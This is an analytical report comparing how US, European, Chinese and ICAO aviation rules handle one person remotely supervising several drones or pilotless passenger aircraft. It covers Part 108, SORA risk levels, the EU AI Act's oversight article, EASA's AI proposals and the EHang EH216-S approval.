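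Starting with cargo seems better. An accident would still endanger people on the ground and in other aircraft, but no passengers would be on board. The company would also learn how supervisors cope with a large aircraft, real air traffic controllers and bad weather, though it would learn less about medical emergencies and frightened passengers. Archer could combine the two approaches if it completes its purchase of Wisk, because its own air taxi, the Midnight, has a pilot.

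### The FAA's automation framework

The FAA's 2026 strategy refers to the Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation, which is part of the agency's aircraft certification work. The FAA wants to use the framework "to enable more complex drone operations" and expects safety management systems to be central to evaluating automation.

A framework of this kind could fill a gap. The FAA has detailed rules for both equipment and pilots, but remote supervision moves work from pilots to equipment. Someone has to check that every task the pilot used to do is now assigned to a machine that can do it or a person who has time for it.

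The strategy groups the framework with research, though, and puts the Part 108 rule and new waivers under a separate goal for modernising regulations. So the framework is more likely to shape how the FAA judges future applications than to give a company permission to operate. An air-taxi maker still needs an approved design and either an exemption or a new rule for each requirement that its aircraft can't meet.

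### Which conditions the rules protect

Meaningful oversight needs authority, information, time, and competence with attention. The two routes protect these very unevenly.

| Condition | Proposed Part 108 | Existing passenger rules |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A coordinator has tactical oversight, but the operations supervisor has the final say | The pilot in command has the final say |
| Information | Manufacturers make most of the choices about displays | The FAA examines the crew's displays and alerts when it certifies the design |
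| Time | No general standard for how quickly a person must be able to respond | The FAA examines crew responses that the safety case relies on |
| Competence | The company decides who is qualified, and certificate holders need a training programme | Pilots need licences, ratings and regular checks, all designed for flying one aircraft |
| Attention | Depends mostly on the ratio and the company's procedures | Limits on duty hours and a minimum crew for each aircraft, with no test of watching several |

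Part 108 is weakest at ensuring that coordinators have enough time to act. A company could appoint a well-trained coordinator and give them a clear screen, but assign them so many drones that they could not intervene before a collision. The FAA should require applicants to state whether they rely on the coordinator to prevent collisions or on the drones alone, because the coordinator's job title would be the same in either case.

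The passenger rules look much stronger, but much of the protection they provide depends on having a pilot in the cockpit, so each exemption for a missing pilot removes part of it. An exemption from the crew-station rule, for example, would remove the guarantee that someone is looking after only that aircraft. The FAA could make up for the lost protection by attaching conditions to each exemption, such as a tested ratio of aircraft to supervisors, a maximum response time or a reserve supervisor on every shift. Wisk would then have to show that its supervisors can meet those conditions while overseeing three aircraft.

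## Getting approval in Europe, in China and under international rules

In Europe, a company that wants one person to watch several aircraft may face two sets of rules. The drone rules depend mainly on the danger a flight poses to people on the ground and in other aircraft. The AI rules, which EASA is still writing, depend on how much the software decides and how much harm a mistake could cause. Wisk describes its flight software as conventional, so its air taxi would probably have to meet only the drone rules. A delivery fleet that uses machine learning to choose its routes would have to meet both.

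### Europe's drone categories

EU law divides drone flights into three categories. Flights in the open category need no authorisation, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms and stay below 120 metres and within the pilot's sight. A delivery service that covers a whole town can't keep its drones in sight, so its flights fall outside this category.

In Europe, most drone deliveries fall into the specific category, in which a company usually assesses the risks and asks the national aviation authority for permission. The certified category covers the most dangerous flights, including all flights that carry people. Much like airline flights, these require a certified aircraft and a certified operator.

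The EU has adopted airworthiness rules for certified drones and operating rules for air taxis with a pilot on board, but not yet the operating and licensing rules that a pilotless passenger service would need. Wisk therefore couldn't avoid its difficulties with the FAA by starting in Europe.

In all three categories, EU law makes the remote pilot responsible for conducting the flight safely. If the drone flies itself, the pilot has to monitor its course and remain able to change it at any time. A flight in which the pilot cannot intervene is an "autonomous operation", which needs an authority's approval and is not allowed in the open category.

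Under EASA's guidance on the drone rules, lost links and emergency procedures do not make a flight autonomous. But on a strict reading of its AI guidance, an aircraft whose AI makes new decisions after losing its link belongs at Level 3. The same few minutes of flight could therefore count as ordinary remote piloting under the drone rules and advanced automation under the AI guidance. A company that has to meet both should settle the question with EASA early, because the answer affects how much evidence it needs.

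### How SORA measures the risk

Companies in the specific category usually assess their flights with SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method, and EASA adopted version 2.5 in 2025.

The company first works out the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It then works out the risk of meeting crewed aircraft from the type of airspace. Precautions can lower both. SORA combines the results into a level from I to VI, called a SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). The level determines how strictly the company has to meet a standard list of safety objectives.

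Suppose a delivery drone is two metres across, flies at up to 30 metres a second and serves a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Size, speed and population | Ground risk class 6 |
| Most people below are indoors | Ground risk class 5 |
| The drone has a tested parachute | Ground risk class 4 |
| It flies low over a built-up area, outside controlled airspace | Air risk class c |
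| Ground and air risk together | SAIL IV |

If the company shows that crewed aircraft seldom fly there, the authority may lower the air risk to class b, which brings the operation down to SAIL III.

An air taxi with a 15-metre wingspan, flying at 120 knots over the same suburb, would start in ground risk class 8. Any operation that is still above class 7 after precautions are taken into account belongs in the certified category, even with nobody on board.

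Several of SORA's objectives concern the remote crew, including their training, fitness for duty and teamwork. Another requires a control station that doesn't confuse or exhaust them. At SAIL III, the company can support its claim to meet this objective by inspecting or analysing the design. At SAIL IV, it needs demonstrations or simulations. At SAIL VI, the authority or another competent body must also witness the evaluation.

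In the example, showing that few crewed aircraft fly overhead would therefore also reduce the evidence required about the pilot's screen. That makes some sense for one drone, since a mistake is less likely to cause a collision, but much less for a pilot with ten drones, who has just as many to track at SAIL III as at SAIL IV. An authority should ask for a simulation at either level before it approves a high ratio of drones to pilots.

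SORA also requires a drone to begin carrying out an avoidance command within five seconds of the pilot giving it in air risk class b, and within three seconds in class c. Even a geostationary satellite link could meet those limits, but they don't include the time the pilot takes to notice the traffic and decide what to do. In NASA's simulations, that time was usually longer than the link delay.

### One pilot with several drones

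Under EASA's predefined risk assessments, a pilot may operate only one drone at a time and may not hand it over to another control station. Companies can use these assessments instead of doing a full SORA for common types of flight. SORA itself sets no maximum number of drones per pilot.

A company that wants a higher ratio of drones to operators has to justify it under SORA. It can use the objectives on training, teamwork and control-station design, but none of them gives a method for deciding whether five drones are too many for one operator. National authorities assess most of these applications, so two countries could reach different decisions about the same control station.

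An experienced company with a light UAS (unmanned aircraft system) operator certificate can also authorise its own operations within limits that the authority sets. Those limits should include the supervision ratio, because otherwise the company that saves money by adding drones would also decide whether doing so is safe.

### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias and override its decisions. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state. These requirements cover authority and information well, but they don't directly address the time a person needs to intervene, which is often the hardest condition to meet in the air.

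A literal stop button would be dangerous on an aircraft, because switching off the software that keeps it stable would make it crash. For an air taxi, the nearest equivalent is a command to hold or to land at a suitable site.

The AI Act applies Article 14 to aircraft only indirectly, because aviation already has its own approval system. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation law. The European Commission must now take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, when it writes aviation rules for AI that serves as a safety component. The Act's list of affected products includes unmanned aircraft and the equipment that controls them remotely, so it covers control stations.

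The wording "take account of" gives the Commission some freedom. It could accept a monitored automatic landing where another industry would need a stop button. But Article 108 covers only Articles 8 to 15, which deal with the system itself. The duty to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority is in Article 26, so the aviation rules have to impose it separately. Otherwise, a company could assign an unprepared person to a well-designed control station.

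In June 2026, the EU Council gave final approval to a revision that simplifies the Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission's original proposal would also have amended the Basic Regulation, so companies should work from the amended versions of both laws.

### EASA's first AI proposal

EASA is turning these requirements into aviation rules in two steps. It published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers Level 1 and 2 AI that learns from data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA left reinforcement learning, generative AI and systems that reason from stored knowledge for later.

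Under the proposal, the required evidence would depend on how much authority the software has and how it affects safety. EASA explained two further limits in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry. At first, companies would not be allowed to use AI for the most critical functions, and safety-related AI would not be allowed to keep learning in service. Companies would have to train it offline and release each new version through a documented process.

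The ban on software learning in service is especially useful for remote supervision. Supervisors learn from experience what their aircraft normally do, and software that changed a little every day would make that knowledge unreliable. Because the software changes only when a new version is released, the company also knows when it has to repeat its tests.

The second proposal will connect these general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the rulemaking task, lists the regulations that EASA intends to amend, including those for drone operations, the airworthiness of certified drones, air taxis, aircrew licences and air traffic control. Until EASA amends these regulations, a drone company can use the first proposal as a guide to what EASA will expect, but can't get its fleet approved under that proposal.

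The larger gap is Level 3. The first proposal leaves it out, so it doesn't cover a fleet of twenty self-directing drones whose single operator only responds to alerts. EASA's 2026 draft guidance covers Level 3 but isn't a rule, so a company might be tempted to call such a fleet Level 2.

Some of an operator's AI may run only on the ground. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output without that check in a safety-related task, the tool should need qualification. Software that chooses which supervisor takes over an aircraft could fall into either category. If a shift manager only clicks "accept", the choice has not been checked, so the company should qualify the tool.

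### What followed the consultation

Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by 10 September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal. EASA had planned to publish that proposal during 2026.

Ryan also describes a competition at EASA's AI conference that week, which had 50 entries and ten finalists. One finalist was a cockpit assistant from the Spanish company Kairós that helps crews organise information and compare options. Kairós said that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Such a product fits the proposal easily, but it is very different from software that flies a fleet and alerts a person when something goes wrong.

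Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any such software at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, or at Level 3B before 2050. The proposal itself does not set these dates. If Mitchell is right, a company that wants to fly sooner has a strong reason to keep machine learning out of its aircraft's decisions.

### Objections from pilots and other professionals

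The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority". It warned against any rules that could be read as giving AI even limited authority where safety is critical. It also wants regulators to hold AI to the same standards as other aircraft systems and to reject "black box" systems whose workings nobody can follow.

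The first demand goes too far. It would rule out most of Level 2, where software can act automatically under supervision. It would also prevent an aircraft from using AI to avoid traffic that its radar detects only a mile away, when a remote pilot's command would arrive too late. The association has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs as well as passengers.

The association's demand for equal standards is much stronger, because a failure is just as dangerous to passengers whether it comes from a neural network or a faulty valve. The association also points out that AI may stop giving answers, or make them up without warning, in conditions it wasn't designed for. A supervisor of several aircraft would find it hard to catch an invented answer, because checking it takes attention away from the other aircraft.

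EASA (2025) surveyed aviation professionals about eight imagined uses of AI. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. About two-thirds rejected at least one use, but opposition to each use may have been much lower. If the answers were independent, a 13% rejection rate for each use would produce that result. A strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision by EASA and national authorities.

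Respondents also worried that people would lose skills as AI took over their tasks. That concern is well founded for remote supervisors, who would get little practice handling emergencies.

The survey did not cover passengers, who may feel differently about an aircraft with no pilot on board. According to money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026), EASA has been preparing a survey of the public that includes a question on whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment. The answers will help gauge public trust, but they can't show whether an operator could intervene in time.

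### How China approved the EH216-S

China has gone further than Europe or the United States by approving a pilotless passenger aircraft. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) had no airworthiness rules for such an aircraft, so it wrote a set just for EHang's two-seat EH216-S.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | EHang applies for a type certificate |
| February 2022 | CAAC issues special conditions for the design |
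| October 2023 | CAAC approves the design |
| December 2023 | An EH216-S receives an airworthiness certificate |
| April 2024 | CAAC approves EHang's production system |
| March 2025 | Companies in Guangzhou and Hefei receive operator certificates |
| August 2026 | The Hefei company still cannot sell tickets to the general public |

China submitted an English version of the special conditions to ICAO's 2022 assembly as *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022). The conditions treat the aircraft, ground control station and data links as one system. CAAC therefore had to consider the control station when it approved the design, a sensible approach for any remotely supervised aircraft.

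The conditions define the remote crew as the remote operator and anyone else who takes a direct part in operating the aircraft. Separate sections cover the control station's warnings, its sound and video, data recording, lost links and the transfer of an aircraft between stations. Another section covers manual flight from the ground, which Wisk's control station would not offer. The aircraft must also be controllable without exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength, so a design that depends on constant vigilance would not meet the conditions.

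### More operators than aircraft

CAAC attached strict limits to the design approval. The EH216-S's *Type Certificate Data Sheet* of October 2023 requires at least two remote operators, with observers added as necessary. The aircraft may fly only by day, in airspace set aside for it, over sparsely populated areas and within the remote crew's sight. It may not fly over water or in rain, snow, fog or thunderstorms. Its maximum height is 120 metres above the ground, and its top speed in level flight is 90 kilometres an hour.

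The data sheet does not specify how many aircraft those two operators may watch. It describes a system with one model of aircraft, one control station and one link, which suggests two operators for each aircraft. Even with both seats full, that would be one operator per passenger, whereas Wisk plans one for every twelve.

These limits make oversight much easier. People who can see the aircraft don't depend entirely on its sensors to know where it is, and they can notice smoke that doesn't appear on a screen. No other traffic should be nearby. There is still little time to act, because at top speed the aircraft covers a kilometre in 40 seconds, and it could descend from its maximum height at three metres a second in the same time.

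The control link runs over a private connection on a 4G mobile network. This is reasonable for short flights close to the operators, but flights over a city would need more evidence, because the aircraft might switch masts often and share the network with large crowds. The control station has two computers and a backup power supply, whose batteries must be at least half full before take-off. The aircraft must land with at least 25% of its charge left.

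CAAC could relax these limits as EHang gains experience, and later versions of the data sheet may differ. But the original approval covered something closer to a supervised sightseeing ride than an air taxi service, and it is not evidence that one person can watch several passenger aircraft.

### What the operator certificates allow

The two certificates of March 2025 are for "human-carrying" flights rather than "passenger transportation". EHang explains that passenger transportation means regular flights on public routes with tickets on general sale. Human-carrying flights follow the operator's own routes and can be cancelled at short notice, and their tickets are sold through designated outlets, such as a counter at a scenic spot.

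Under the certificates, each flight takes off and lands at the same place. EHang planned to apply later for flights between two places and to move gradually towards urban air taxis. This is a prudent start because the crew can keep the landing site clear themselves. It also means that the flights so far provide little evidence about diverting to another vertiport, one of a supervisor's most important decisions.

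EHang said in 2025 that people in Guangzhou and Hefei would be able to buy tickets. 吴 reports that about a year and a half of internal trial operations followed in both cities. The public could book flights in Hefei through a phone app, and passengers rated the service 4.94 out of 5 on average. Passengers can judge a flight's comfort, but they would not know if an operator had missed a warning.

EHang's roughly 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei are more informative, but even if none ended in a serious accident, they would only rule out serious accident rates above about six per 10,000 flights, with 95% confidence. To judge the oversight, a regulator would also need to know how often and how quickly operators intervened, and what they missed. The data sheet and EHang's explanation of its certificates don't include any of this or describe how the command centre divides its work.

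China's national drone regulation, in force since January 2024, allows "distributed operation", which splits the control of a drone among several stations or terminals so that no single person needs to be able to operate the whole system. Companies must apply for permission to fly this way. This could relieve an overloaded operator, but it also makes it harder to find someone who understood the whole system and can answer for an accident.

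EHang is offering its approvals as a model for other countries. According to 吴, the company says its "Fast Track" programme could cut the time to start a service from years to months, and Sri Lanka was the first country to join. In August, EHang also said it was trying to get a commercial operating certificate in Thailand by the end of 2026. Another regulator can reasonably reuse the Chinese test results for the motors and batteries, but it should not assume that the same two operators can manage flights over a crowded city or in airspace with other traffic, because CAAC's original approval covered neither.

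### ICAO's standards for remote pilots

ICAO writes standards for international flights, and its member countries put them into national law or declare how their rules differ. A country can set its own rules for domestic air taxis, although many base their domestic rules on ICAO's. Under Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, a pilotless aircraft needs special permission from every country it flies over.

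ICAO's standards for a remote pilot licence have applied since November 2022. They require training and assessment based on what the pilot can do, including tasks that differ from flying on board. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would allow flight coordinators without a pilot certificate, who would not meet these standards for an international flight.

ICAO set 26 November 2026 as the date from which countries should apply its control link standards and its first standards for operating remotely piloted aircraft, which are in a new Part IV of Annex 6. Together, these standards suit large cargo drones that cross borders under instrument flight rules, with a certified aircraft, a certified operator and a licensed remote pilot. ICAO did not write them for passenger flights.

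These standards do not support Wisk's ratio. ICAO's *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* does not cover operations in which one control station manages more than one aircraft at a time, or autonomous aircraft that nobody can manage in real time. ICAO provides for one pilot handing control of an aircraft to another, but it has not worked out how one pilot could safely control several aircraft at once.

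That omission doesn't prohibit domestic flights in which one person supervises several aircraft, but it leaves companies with no international standard to cite in support of them. It also leaves countries with no agreed basis for accepting each other's ratios of aircraft to supervisors. An air taxi service between Copenhagen and Malmö, for example, would need both Denmark and Sweden to accept its ratio.

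### Comparing the rules

Only China has approved a pilotless passenger aircraft, and it did so with at least two operators on the ground. Delivery companies have more freedom to assign several drones to one operator in the United States and Europe, where regulators can approve this case by case.

| Rules | Who is responsible | What intervention is required | What ratio is allowed | Are passengers covered? |
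|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, proposed Part 108 | The company, with an operations supervisor who has the final say | A flight coordinator can send high-level commands | No fixed maximum; depends on the system and operation | No |
| United States, existing passenger rules | The pilot in command and the airline | The pilot can take any action that safety requires | At least one pilot per aircraft, unless the FAA changes the rules or grants exemptions | Yes, but the rules presume a pilot on board |
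| Europe, specific category | The operator, and the remote pilot for each flight | The pilot can change the drone's course at any time, unless the authority approves autonomous operation | One drone per pilot under predefined assessments; otherwise case by case | No |
| Europe, certified category | The certified operator; the remote crew's duties await further rules | Not yet settled for pilotless passenger flights | Not yet settled | Yes, but the operating rules for pilotless flights are missing |
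| China, EH216-S approval | The certified operator; the division of duties within the crew is not public | The crew keeps the aircraft in sight; detailed intervention procedures are not public | At least two remote operators; no published maximum number of aircraft | Yes, up to two per aircraft |
| ICAO standards | The operator and the remote pilot in command | The pilot manages the flight in real time, except during a lost link | None; ICAO's manual leaves out control of several aircraft from one station | No |
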